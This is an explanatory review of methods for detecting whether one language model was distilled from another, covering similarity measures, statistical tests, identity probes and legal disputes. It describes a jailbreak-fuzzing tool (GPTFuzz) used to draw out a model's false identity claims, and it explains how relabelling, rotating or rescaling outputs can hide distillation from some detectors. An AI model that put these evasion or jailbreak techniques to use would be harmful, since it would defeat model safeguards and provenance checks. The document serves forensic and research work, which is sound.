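# Detecting whether one AI model was distilled from another: similarity measures and what they miss

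## What distillation is and what an investigator can compare

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it because a small student can gain much of a large teacher's ability at a lower cost than repeating the teacher's training. If the teacher's owner has not agreed to this, the student's owner has little reason to admit it, so an investigator may have only the finished model (the suspect model) and a pool of candidate teachers to compare it with.

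Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, describe the usual procedure for large language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A developer picks a base model as the student, sends a list of prompts to the teacher, and stores each prompt with the teacher's answer. The developer then fine-tunes the student on these pairs, which means training it further so that it answers as the teacher does. With reasoning models, the developer also collects the reasoning trace, the intermediate working that a model writes before its final answer, keeps only the better examples, and trains the student on trace and answer together (Zhang, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*). At each position in the teacher's text, training slightly adjusts the student's weights (the numbers that make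 up the model) to make the token the teacher wrote more probable.

### Probabilities, labels and text

What the student can learn depends on how much of the teacher's output the developer gets to see. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained students on the teacher's full probabilities. An image classifier computes a score s for every class and turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

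pₖ = exp(sₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ),

where τ, the temperature, controls how evenly the probability spreads. Suppose the scores for one photograph are 5 for cat, 2 for lynx and 0 for truck. At τ = 1 the probabilities come to about 95%, 5% and less than 1%. At τ = 4 they are 57%, 27% and 16%, and the student can now learn that this cat looks a good deal more like a lynx than like a truck. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) gives this as the key idea of the method: the probabilities contain much more information about an image than the class label does. A developer who receives only the label "cat" has to work out where the teacher draws its boundaries from many separate examples.

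For text generators, Kim and Rush introduced a variant in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016). They trained a teacher to translate, had it translate the training sentences, and trained the student on those translations as if they were correct. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation in machine translation, points out that the student's developer then needs no human translations. The developer doesn't need the teacher's probabilities either, which matters because the companies behind leading models generally keep internal states private, as *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) notes of GPT-5. Most disputed cases therefore concern training on generated text.

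### How it differs from taking the weights

A competitor can also obtain a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) by breaking into a server or by ignoring the licence on a published copy, then release it under a new name, with or without fine-tuning it first. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026) treats this repackaging as a separate violation from distillation, in which the copier builds a working substitute without access to the original weights.

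A fine-tuned copy starts from the victim's weights and usually stays close to them, whereas a distilled student starts from its own base model and has weights that resemble that base. For example, the makers of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B disclosed that its base was a model from Alibaba's Qwen family and its teacher was DeepSeek-R1. *AttnDiff* (2026) compares models through their attention, the internal mechanism that weighs earlier tokens against each other. It gave this student and three other distilled models similarity scores of at least 0.98 with their bases. An investigator with only that result would correctly identify Qwen as the ancestor but learn nothing about DeepSeek-R1.

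### When it becomes a dispute

Most distillation is uncontroversial. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to distill Claude models, but it also calls the technique legitimate and says that leading labs routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. Similar accusations have continued. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) relays reports of the most recent ones, which concern OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

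Complaints about distillation usually rest on a contract. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the terms of most commercial model services forbid customers from training competing models on the outputs. OpenAI's *Business terms* contain such a clause and separately ban "model extraction or stealing attacks". Its services agreement allows for a "Permitted Exception", so the same training run can be allowed for one customer and a breach for another. *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) also treats how the developer gained access to the teacher model, and what contract or statute limited that access, as the main legal question.

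Calling distillation theft is harder to sustain. *From Prompt to Clone* (Philipp, 2026) concludes that distillation is unlikely to infringe copyright under existing law. The trade-secret question is more open. Mondaq's *Understanding AI distillation in the trade secret context* gives the defence that US law lets anyone buy a public product and study how it works. It also gives the reply that distillation targets the learned representations inside the model, and so takes more than ordinary reverse engineering of a finished good. Even for a plain contract claim, according to Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law*, the teacher's owner may have to show who acted, under which account, with what intent and with what measurable harm. A similarity score can support the claim that copying took place, but it cannot identify the account holder.

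### Three questions that investigations confuse

An investigator may want to know whether a suspect model learned from another model's outputs at all, which model was its teacher, or which data it trained on. People often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to the others, but the questions require different methods.

Identifying a teacher is easiest when the investigator already knows that one of the candidates is the teacher. A method that ranks candidates will always put one of them on top, even if the suspect model was distilled from none of them. Rawat and colleagues therefore test separately which candidate fits best and whether the evidence is strong enough to confirm distillation. In controlled trials, they trained 19 students on known teachers, and their ranking picked the right teacher for every one. Their detection test, which also requires the top candidate to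 beat the runner-up by a calibrated margin on two sets of prompts, confirmed distillation in only 13. For the other six, the investigator could name the best-fitting candidate but could not show that distillation had occurred.

In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) let their method abstain when no candidate teacher stands out. Abstention means that current evidence supports no candidate in the pool, but one of them may still have supplied training data at an earlier stage. They also warn that successive releases of one model, or models distilled from each other, may produce text too similar for anyone to tell which was the teacher.

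Zhang and colleagues studied the question about data because they wanted to know whether benchmark questions had entered a student's training set and inflated its scores. Their investigator has a question but not the teacher's answer to it, so the method uses the probabilities of the tokens in the student's own response. These tend to be close to 1 when the student trained on the question, while a new question produces more tokens with lower probabilities. The method takes the first 300 or so tokens, finds those whose probability falls below a high reference value, and averages the shortfalls, so a low score suggests the student has seen the question. On a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen questions, it caught 47% of the seen ones. This helps audit a benchmark, but a list of training questions does not identify the teacher, since any capable model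 could have answered them.

### Levels of access

An investigator's access limits which of these questions they can address. The forms of access below can be combined.

| What the investigator has | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Labels or generated text from the suspect | Comparing answers, mistakes and writing habits; searching for marks that the teacher's owner planted |
| Token probabilities from the suspect | Measuring how probable the suspect finds a text that a candidate teacher wrote |
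| The suspect's weights | All of the above, and comparing parameters and internal activity, which mainly reveals the base model |
| An earlier checkpoint of the suspect | Separating what later training changed from what was already there |
| The teacher's own logs | Seeing which accounts sent which prompts, and reusing those prompts to test the suspect |

An investigator with black-box access can query a model and read its outputs but can't see its weights. Some methods described as black-box also need token probabilities. *Queries, Representation & Detection* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) divides access to image classifiers into finer levels, from the top label alone, to the few highest-ranked labels, to the full probabilities, to gradients, which show how the output would change if the input changed slightly.

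More access to a model usually gives firmer evidence. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that methods with access to the weights are markedly more reliable than those that only query the model, because parameters stay fixed while outputs vary from one run to the next. But that comparison is about tracing a model's lineage, and the Qwen example shows that a model can be built from one model and distilled from another. For detecting distillation, weights are most useful because they provide exact token probabilities.

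An earlier checkpoint is valuable but often unavailable. Jang and colleagues warn that if the investigator mistakes a checkpoint that has already been through distillation for a clean one, the comparison hides the change they are looking for. Normally, only the teacher's owner can access the teacher's logs. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, assume that the owner can identify the suspect's queries in those logs and use them as test questions. They list this assumption as a limitation because it may be hard to establish in practice that the suspect trained on those queries.

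### Three terms from statistics

Negative log-likelihood measures how poorly a model predicts a text. The model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it, and the investigator averages the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. If a model gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, the result is about 0.92. If another model gives them 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the result is about 0.14. A low value for a teacher's text might come from training on that teacher's outputs, or the text might be so simple that any model would predict it well. Rawat and colleagues found the raw value unreliable for this reason, so they subtract the value that an earlier checkpoint gives.

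A p-value says how often an innocent explanation would produce evidence at least as strong as the evidence in hand. Chen and Du get theirs by counting. They train shadow models, stand-ins whose history the investigator controls: some learn from the teacher's reasoning traces, others only from reference answers. They then give every model a score that rises with the evidence for distillation. With M innocent shadow models,

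p = (1 + number of innocent shadows that score at least as high as the suspect) / (M + 1).

If none of 50 shadow models trained independently of the teacher reaches the suspect's score, p is 1/51, or about 0.02. If four of them reach it, p is 5/51, or nearly 0.10, and the case is weak. With 50 shadow models, p cannot fall below 1/51, however high the suspect scores. The probability that the suspect was not distilled from the teacher also depends on how plausible the accusation was beforehand, so a p-value of 0.02 does not mean that this probability is 2%.

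The null hypothesis is the innocent explanation, but it differs between methods, so rejecting one method's null hypothesis is not evidence against another's. Chen and Du test whether the suspect's owner trained the suspect without the teacher, and their result assumes that the owner used the same training procedure as the investigator did for the shadows. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same counting formula to test a narrower hypothesis, that the suspect's text on a given subject contains no information about a secret key the teacher's owner used to mark the teacher's outputs. Rawat and colleagues' null hypothesis is that the best candidate's lead over the runner-up is no larger than a set threshold.

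The false-positive rate is the share of innocent models, those with no link to the teacher, that a test wrongly flags. At a 5% rate, a company that screened 1,000 innocent models would falsely accuse the makers of 50 of them; at 0.1%, it would falsely accuse the maker of one. Godinot and colleagues report how many stolen models their methods catch at a 5% rate, while Chang and colleagues use 0.1%, so a higher detection rate in one study may only reflect a higher allowed false-positive rate. Godinot and colleagues also note that fingerprinting, which compares characteristic features of two models' outputs, generally has no theoretical guarantee on false alarms. Researchers can therefore only measure its false-positive rate on the innocent models they test.

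### Five kinds of evidence

The simplest comparison is a surface measure, which scores how closely two models' outputs to the same input agree in labels, words or meaning. Consistently relabelling or restyling the outputs can defeat it. Five other kinds of evidence are meant to overcome that weakness. Relations between outputs show which inputs a model treats as alike, and this pattern can stay the same even when every answer looks different. Sentence structure is the order in which a model uses nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, whatever the words themselves are. Likelihood shifts measure how much the probability the suspect model assigns to a teacher's text rose between an earlier checkpoint and the current one. Planted marks are statistical patterns that the teacher's owner hides in its outputs in advance, hoping a student will learn them in training. Account records come from the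 teacher's side and can link a customer to the prompts that produced the training data.

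## The case for comparing outputs directly

The most obvious way to check whether one model learned from another is to give both the same prompts and compare the answers. The investigator needs only text that any customer can obtain, not logs, weights or an earlier checkpoint. Anyone with the prompts and the scoring rule, including the accused developer, can repeat the comparison. A court can also read two answers side by side without knowing how either model works.

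Comparing outputs should also work because distillation makes the student more likely to produce the teacher's tokens. A student that learned well should therefore answer much as the teacher does. Unrelated models agree on many things too, so careful supporters of this approach look for more agreement than unrelated models show.

### Four ways to score agreement

Label agreement is the share of inputs on which two classifiers choose the same label. Two classifiers that each label 95% of photographs correctly must agree on at least 90% of them, even if neither learned from the other, so label agreement means little without a baseline. The equivalent for text is token agreement, the share of positions at which two answers have the same token.

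N-gram Jaccard overlap compares the n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, in two answers, regardless of where they appear. The investigator divides the number of distinct n-grams that appear in both answers by the number that appear in either.

Embedding cosine is meant to capture meaning. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. For vectors a and b, the score is

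cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where a · b multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. A score of 1 means that the directions are identical.

Suppose two models are asked why the sky is blue. One answers "Air scatters blue light more than red light", and the other answers "Air scatters blue light more strongly than red". Suppose also that each word is one token, and that an embedding model represents the two answers as the vectors (2, 1, 2) and (2, 2, 1). Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but the calculation is the same.

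| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Token agreement | 5 of 8 positions match | 0.63 |
| Jaccard overlap of two-word runs | 5 shared runs out of 9 different ones | 0.56 |
| Embedding cosine | 8 / (3 × 3) | 0.89 |

The extra word "strongly" shifts the rest of the second sentence, so token agreement counts "than" and "red" as mismatches even though both answers contain them. Jaccard overlap loses only the runs around the changes, and the cosine hardly depends on word order.

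The fourth measure uses a language model as a judge. The model receives both answers with written criteria and returns a grade, so it can assess features that are hard to count, such as whether two arguments follow the same order. But judges have biases, and may favour an answer because it comes first.

In *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, Hasan (2026) tested how much distillation changes two of these measures. He trained small Qwen and Llama models on 4,000 answers from larger models of the same families, then compared teacher and student on 1,000 new prompts. Before training, the average embedding cosine between student and teacher was 0.788 for the Qwen pair and 0.814 for the Llama pair. Training raised these averages to 0.862 and 0.874 respectively. He also had a judge guess which of two answers came from the Qwen teacher, showing each pair in both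 orders and keeping only the cases where the judge chose the same answer both times. The judge was right 65.8% of the time before distillation and 58.1% afterwards, compared with 50% for random guessing.

In both results, training on a teacher's text made the student more like the teacher, as expected. But the starting values were already high. The Llama student's cosine was above 0.8 before Hasan trained it on any answers, so treating any cosine above 0.8 as proof of distillation would have produced a false positive. Ranking several candidate teachers avoids the need for a fixed threshold, but Rawat and colleagues found word overlap and embedding cosine unreliable for that too.

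### Scoring well-known models against GPT-4o

In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared the outputs of commercial models whose training histories are mostly secret. Their Response Similarity Evaluation (RSE) gives a judge two answers to the same prompt, one from the model under test and one from a reference model, the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The judge grades style, logical structure and content detail from 0 to 2 each, then gives an overall score from 1 (very dissimilar) to 5 (very similar). The prompts covered general reasoning, mathematics and instruction-following. They also computed the answers' overlap in two-word sequences.

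| Model | RSE score | Two-word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 3.628 | 0.213 |
| Doubao-Pro-32k | 3.720 | 0.216 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.740 | 0.189 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.880 | 0.164 |
| Phi-4 | 4.045 | 0.277 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.102 | 0.220 |
| Qwen-Max-0919 | 4.174 | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 4.240 | 0.269 |

They read the high scores of DeepSeek-V3 and the Qwen models as signs of heavier distillation, and the low scores of Claude, Doubao and Llama as signs of less. An earlier version of GPT-4o scored highest, which supports the measure. As a further check, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the evaluation data, and its score on the general reasoning prompts rose from 3.554 after one pass to 4.222 after three. Some of that rise may come from memorised answers, because they tested the model on the same data they had trained it on.

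The models rank differently depending on the measure. Microsoft's Phi-4, which Lee and colleagues describe as explicitly designed for distillation from GPT, scores below DeepSeek-V3 with the judge but has the highest word overlap in the table, above even the earlier GPT-4o. The scores also lack a baseline from models that weren't distilled, so nobody can tell whether 4.1 is higher than a model trained independently on similar material would score.

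Models with a disclosed teacher give a harder test. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B is a student of DeepSeek-R1, and on the mathematics prompts it scored 3.783 for similarity to its teacher and 3.757 for similarity to OpenAI's o1-preview. DeepSeek-R1 and o1-preview closely resemble each other on this measure (4.679), so a student of one will tend to look like a student of the other. The scores showed that the student resembles both models, but an investigator would struggle to identify the teacher from a gap of 0.026.

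### When a model names another company as its maker

Lee and colleagues' second method, Identity Consistency Evaluation (ICE), tests for a more specific trace, which is the student identifying itself as the teacher. A student may do this if it trained on text in which the teacher introduced itself. Developers usually train their models to give the right name, so asking directly seldom reveals anything. ICE therefore uses GPTFuzz, an open-source jailbreaking tool that searches for prompts that get round a model's training. The tool starts with 50 prompts and places questions, such as which company developed the model, in fictional scenarios. A judge compares each answer with a list of facts about the model's real maker. The tool returns prompts that produce a contradiction to the pool and varies them for the next round.

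The loose score is the share of attempts that produce any contradiction. The strict score counts only answers that wrongly attribute the model to OpenAI or Anthropic or to one of their model families. The hard score also excludes answers to prompts with identity-related keywords, since those prompts may have suggested the answer. DeepSeek-V3 scored 34%, 25% and 7% respectively, so most of its contradictions don't count toward the hard score. GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave suspicious answers most often, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Doubao gave almost none.

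In the most striking case, Qwen-Max, about a third of the strict positives referred to Claude. In several of them, the model declined to play a role and then wrote "I'm Claude, an AI assistant created by Anthropic", much as Claude does when it refuses. A random error is unlikely to reproduce both the refusal and the name. However, Qwen-Max could have learned this text from conversations that users posted online, without its developer querying Claude.

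Public web text now contains many chatbot answers, and any model that trains on it can pick up the wrong name. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, found that 7 of 27 models misstated their identity. Among the earlier cases they collected, Google's Gemini-Pro called itself Baidu's Wenxin when a user asked in Chinese, and GPT-4 identified itself as GPT-3. They compared the models' outputs, found large differences, and concluded that the misstatements were hallucinations, not signs that one company had reused another's model. These differences are reasonable evidence against simple rebranding but weaker evidence against distillation, because a student can learn from a teacher and still produce considerably different output overall.

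A model can also claim to be another model because the question named that model. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), Gemini typically answered that it was Claude, trained by Anthropic, when asked whether it was Claude. Jailbreak prompts can also lead to false identity claims, since many invite role-play. Lee and colleagues had to exclude answers in which DeepSeek-V3 was only playing a character called ChatGPT.

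When a model names its maker correctly, that is equally weak evidence that it was not distilled from another model. Phi-4 usually named Microsoft, or Microsoft together with OpenAI, although it is known to have learned from GPT. Lee and colleagues also compared base models with versions that had gone through instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, the strict score was 21% for the base model and zero for the instruction-tuned version. They take the higher figure to mean that base models are more distilled, but the instruction-tuned version started with everything the base model had learned. The simpler explanation is that later training taught it the right name.

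Newer models show the same instability. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) put indirect identity questions to 16 models and recorded how often each directly gave a wrong identity. The rates ran from 0 to 82%. Moonshot's Kimi dropped from 61% in K2.5 to 11% in K2.6, and Qwen from 74% in 3.5-Plus to 14% in 3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain suggest that the developers strengthened their identity training, but they did not test this, and they call their results correlational. Users had often reported that Kimi introduced itself as Claude, but by July RedUSERS had run the headline *Kimi ya no se presenta como Claude* (2026), "Kimi no longer introduces itself as Claude". A wrong name is a reason to investigate, but a developer can easily remove it, and a model that was not distilled can acquire it by accident.

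### Testing agreement against unrelated models

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, supply the baseline that the GPT-4o scores lack. They ask whether a suspect agrees with a claimed parent more than it agrees with models that are certainly not its parents. The prompts are unfinished sentences with no obvious next word, such as "The surgeon prepared the instruments for a delicate". Each model supplies one token, which avoids the alignment problem in the blue-sky example. Over T prompts, the agreement between parent f and suspect g is

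μ = (1/T) Σⱼ 1[f(xⱼ) = g(xⱼ)],

where the bracketed term is 1 if the two tokens match and 0 otherwise.

Unrelated models match surprisingly often. Average agreement was 33% across the pretrained models in one of the two benchmarks, and two sizes of GPT-2 reached 64%, so no single threshold could separate derived models from unrelated ones. The tester therefore computes the same share, μᵢ, for each control model (one that others developed independently for a similar purpose) and tests the null hypothesis that μ is no greater than μᵢ.

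Suppose the suspect matches the claimed parent on 45% of 1,000 prompts and the nearest control on 38%. A z-test divides the lead by the variation to expect from drawing a limited number of prompts:

z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/T),

where p̄ is the average of the two shares. Here z is about 3.2, and chance alone would produce a lead that large less than once in a thousand tries. If the parent matched on only 40%, z would be about 0.9 and the lead could easily be luck.

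With many controls, some comparison may look significant by chance. The Holm-Bonferroni correction guards against this by holding smaller p-values to stricter limits. With ten controls and an overall error rate of 5%, the smallest p-value must be no more than 0.05/10, the next no more than 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The tester declares descent only if the parent beats every control.

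Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 public models with between 30 million and 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90 to 95% of the parent-child pairs they identified were correct (precision), and they found 80 to 90% of the real pairs (recall). Those are strong results for a method that uses one token at a time. The true parent was the most similar model in 93% of cases in one benchmark and 89% in the other.

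However, the correction accounts only for chance in which prompts were sampled. Two models can also agree unusually often because they trained on similar data, and adding prompts then makes the false match more convincing. In the benchmark of smaller and more varied models, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. The controls matter even more, since precision in that benchmark fell below 10% with only four controls chosen at random. A coding model needs other coding models as controls, or ordinary programming habits will look like evidence of distillation.

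The tester's main limitation for detecting distillation is that it was built to detect fine-tuning and similar adaptation, which preserve most of the parent's weights and therefore most of its next-token choices. Given a distilled student, it would probably identify the student's base model rather than its teacher, as attention patterns did for DeepSeek's Qwen student. The benchmark of smaller models lists DistilGPT2, which was distilled from GPT-2, as a pretrained model rather than a descendant of GPT-2. The 90 to 95% precision therefore does not apply to accusations that a developer trained on another model's text.

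When the student and teacher don't share weights, direct comparison relies on the training text to make their outputs similar. It assumes that the student gives the same classes the same labels as the teacher, or uses similar words in a similar order. This assumption will probably hold if the developer trains the student on the teacher's answers unchanged, but the developer can change the labels or wording before training.

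## How a systematic transformation hides copying

A developer can hide where a student came from by changing the teacher's outputs according to a fixed rule. If T(x) is the teacher's output for input x and g is the rule, a perfect copy gives

S(x) = g(T(x)).

The transformation might rename a classifier's labels, turn scores between 0 and 1 into percentages, or translate every answer into Portuguese. The developer can apply it to the training data, so that the student learns it, or to the finished model's answers before customers see them. The developer may also have an innocent reason, such as matching the category names a product already used.

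A surface measure compares the teacher's output T(x) with the suspect's transformed output g(T(x)), so the score depends on g as well as on how closely the suspect follows the teacher. For a perfect copy, label agreement is the share of inputs whose label g leaves unchanged. It is 100% if g changes nothing and zero if g renames every label, although the suspect copied the teacher equally in both cases. If g is one-to-one, so that different teacher outputs always become different suspect outputs, anyone who knows g can reverse it and recover the teacher's answers.

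This has already caused problems for tests on image classifiers. Guan, Liang and He (2022) point out in *Are You Stealing My Model?* that tests built around a particular wrong label fail once a copier adapts the model to a task without that label, so they compare pairs of outputs instead. A simple baseline from Godinot and colleagues takes images that the teacher misclassifies and checks whether the suspect gives the same wrong label. It did about as well as much more complex methods on two benchmarks, but it also fails if the wrong label has a different name in the suspect.

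### Renaming three labels

Suppose a teacher sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes, and uses each label a third of the time. The developer renames the labels so that cat becomes dog, dog becomes fox and fox becomes cat, then trains a student on the renamed labels. The student gives the renamed label for 90% of photographs and splits its errors evenly between the other two labels.

| Teacher's label | Suspect says cat | Suspect says dog | Suspect says fox |
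|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Dog | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| Fox | 90% | 5% | 5% |

The two models agree on only 5% of photographs. A suspect that picked labels at random would agree with the teacher on 33%, so the copy scores lower on label agreement than a model that guesses.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one model's output reduces uncertainty about the other's. For labels s and t from the suspect and the teacher, it is

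I(S;T) = Σ p(s,t) log₂ [p(s,t) / (p(s) p(t))],

where p(s,t) is the share of inputs with that pair of labels, and p(s) and p(t) are the shares for each label on its own. In the example, three pairs have probability 0.3 and six have probability 1/60, whereas every pair would have probability 1/9 if the models were unrelated. The sum is therefore 0.9 × log₂ 2.7 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.15, or about 1.02 bits. The maximum for three equally common labels is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and random guessing would score zero. The names of the labels appear nowhere in the calculation, only how often they occur together.

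The low agreement is itself a clue. Over 300 photographs, random guessing would produce about 100 matches, give or take 8, and this suspect produces 15. Cohen's kappa, which Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, list among the standard measures for classifiers, makes this visible by correcting for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

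The similarity measure is 0 at chance level and −0.425 here. Two models are very unlikely to disagree this consistently unless one model's answers depend on the other's or both models' answers depend on the photographs.

But a developer can easily remove this clue by swapping only dogs and foxes and leaving cats alone. Agreement is 90% on cats and 5% on each of the other two labels, which averages to one third. Kappa is zero, so the copy looks like a random guesser on both measures, although the mutual information is still 1.02 bits.

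### Which changes leave a score alone

Klabunde and colleagues call a measure invariant to a set of transformations if its score stays the same when either model's outputs go through any of them. Such a measure cannot distinguish outputs that differ only by one of those transformations, so they advise against using renaming-invariant measures on classifier outputs, because two models that are certain of different classes would count as equivalent. That is good advice for someone deciding whether one classifier can replace another. An investigator who suspects renaming needs a renaming-invariant measure, and has to accept that it will also miss some real differences.

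Numerical outputs allow several intermediate choices. Suppose a teacher grades 1,000 essays from 1 to 4 and gives each grade to 250 of them. The table compares a suspect that assigns the four grades at random with one that copies every grade but changes it by a rule.

| Suspect's grades for the teacher's 1, 2, 3, 4 | Exact agreement | Cosine | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation | Mutual information |
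|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled: 2, 4, 6, 8 | 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 bits |
| Ten added: 11, 12, 13, 14 | 0% | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 2 bits |
| Squared: 1, 4, 9, 16 | 25% | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1 | 2 bits |
| Scrambled: 3, 1, 4, 2 | 0% | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | 2 bits |
| Random, unrelated to the teacher's | about 25% | about 0.83 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

The cosine treats each model's 1,000 grades as one long vector. Multiplying every grade in a copy by the same positive number changes the vector's length but not its direction, so the cosine stays at 1. Pearson correlation is the cosine after subtracting each model's average grade, so adding a constant to every grade doesn't change it either. Rank correlation is the Pearson correlation of the grades' positions when sorted from lowest to highest, so it is unchanged by any rule that preserves their order. None of these measures detects the scrambled copy,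 which has the same cosine as the random grader, even though someone with the four-line key could recover every grade the teacher gave.

Many models produce a list of numbers for each input, such as a probability for every class. The investigator can put the teacher's numbers in a table X and the suspect's in a table Y, with one row per input and one column per number in the list. The same column may represent different things in X and Y.

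Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids matching columns. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a way to compare the inner layers of networks. The investigator first subtracts each column's average. Multiplying two rows entry by entry and adding up the results then gives a number for how alike the model treats those two inputs. CKA compares these numbers across the two models, and in its linear form it simplifies to

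CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Rotating all of a model's rows together changes every entry but not the relations between rows, so CKA stays the same.

Canonical correlation allows for a wider set of transformations, namely any reversible linear mixing of the columns. The investigator finds a weighted sum of the teacher's columns and a weighted sum of the suspect's columns that correlate as strongly as possible, repeats this for further pairs of sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. The weights can take any values, so they can undo the mixing.

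Suppose the teacher's rows for three inputs are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and the suspect rotates each by a quarter turn to get (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, −1). The cosine between the two models' rows is 0 for every input, while CKA and canonical correlation are both 1. If the suspect instead triples only the first column of the teacher's rows, CKA falls to 0.85 and canonical correlation stays at 1.

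| Measure | Changes to one model's outputs that leave the score unchanged | A change that can alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | None | Renaming a label |
| Cosine | Multiplying by a positive number | Adding a constant |
| Pearson correlation | Multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant | Squaring |
| Rank correlation | Any strictly increasing function | Scrambling the order |
| Mutual information | Any one-to-one relabelling | Merging two labels |
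| Linear CKA | Rotating, reflecting or reordering the columns, scaling them all equally, adding a constant to a column | Stretching one column more than another |
| Canonical correlation | Any invertible linear map, adding a constant to a column | A curved function of the columns |

The first four rows follow from the definitions. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, confirm that renaming labels does not change mutual information. Kornblith and colleagues describe how the last two measures behave under linear maps, and Klabunde and colleagues cover added constants. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) also describes canonical correlation as invariant to invertible affine maps, which are invertible linear maps plus a constant.

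*REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for tracing copied language models, describes CKA as invariant to "columnwise scaling". However, its theorem covers only uniform scaling, which multiplies the whole table by a single positive number. Stretching columns by different amounts changes CKA, as the drop to 0.85 shows, so a developer could do this to lower the score.

### Why the most forgiving measure is not the best

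If g could be a different rule for every input, any model would be a transformation of any other, and S(x) = g(T(x)) would no longer describe copying. Each additional transformation a measure allows gives unrelated models more ways to match, so a match becomes weaker evidence of copying.

Two models' accuracy raises the mutual information between their answers, just as it raises their label agreement. Suppose two independently trained classifiers for the cat, dog and fox photographs are each right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated and spread evenly over the wrong labels. Their answers share about 1.03 bits of mutual information, slightly more than the copy in the renaming example. Renaming one classifier's labels would not change this score. Mutual information can therefore show that two models' answers are related even when their labels have different names, but not that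 one model learned from the other.

Kornblith and colleagues reject mutual information for comparing inner layers, partly because some networks are fully invertible, meaning that each layer keeps everything needed to reconstruct the input. Any two layers of such a network have the maximum possible mutual information, however differently they organise that information. This is less of a problem for labels, because a classifier discards almost everything about a photograph except its class.

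#### Scores that rise when data are scarce

With a limited number of inputs, some pairs of labels will occur together too often by chance. Mutual information cannot fall below zero, so these accidents push the average up. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the approximate excess for models with r and s possible labels and n inputs:

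(r − 1)(s − 1) / 2n nats,

where one nat is about 1.44 bits. With three labels each and 100 photographs, the excess is about 0.03 bits, which hardly affects a score of 1.02. With ten labels each and 500 inputs, two unrelated classifiers would appear to share about 0.12 bits.

Subtracting the excess works only when there are enough inputs for the number of possible outputs. In *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026), the same correction averaged 0.11 bits when data were plentiful and 3.7 bits when they were sparse. In the sparse case, it pushed some results as low as −3.2 bits, which is impossible. Several more elaborate corrections also failed in the sparse case, but their errors were harder to notice because the results weren't obviously impossible.

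Mutual information is most misleading when every output is different. Jerdee and colleagues describe an algorithm that puts each object into a group of its own. This grouping reveals nothing about the true groups, but its mutual information with them is the highest possible, because each group contains only one true kind of object. If an investigator treated each complete text answer as a label, every suspect would get the maximum score against every teacher, because long answers almost never repeat word for word.

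One correction to mutual information subtracts the average score of random labellings with the same group sizes, so that an unrelated model scores zero on average. Jerdee and colleagues prefer to subtract the information needed to describe the table of joint counts, because with very many groups that table alone can reveal the reference labelling. Mutual information is also commonly scaled to a score from 0 to 1 by dividing it by the average entropy of both labellings, where entropy is the uncertainty in one model's labels. Jerdee and colleagues warn that this divisor changes with the candidate, which can change the ranking, so they divide by the entropy of the fixed reference labelling alone. An investigator ranking several possible teachers against one suspect would use the suspect's labelling as the reference.

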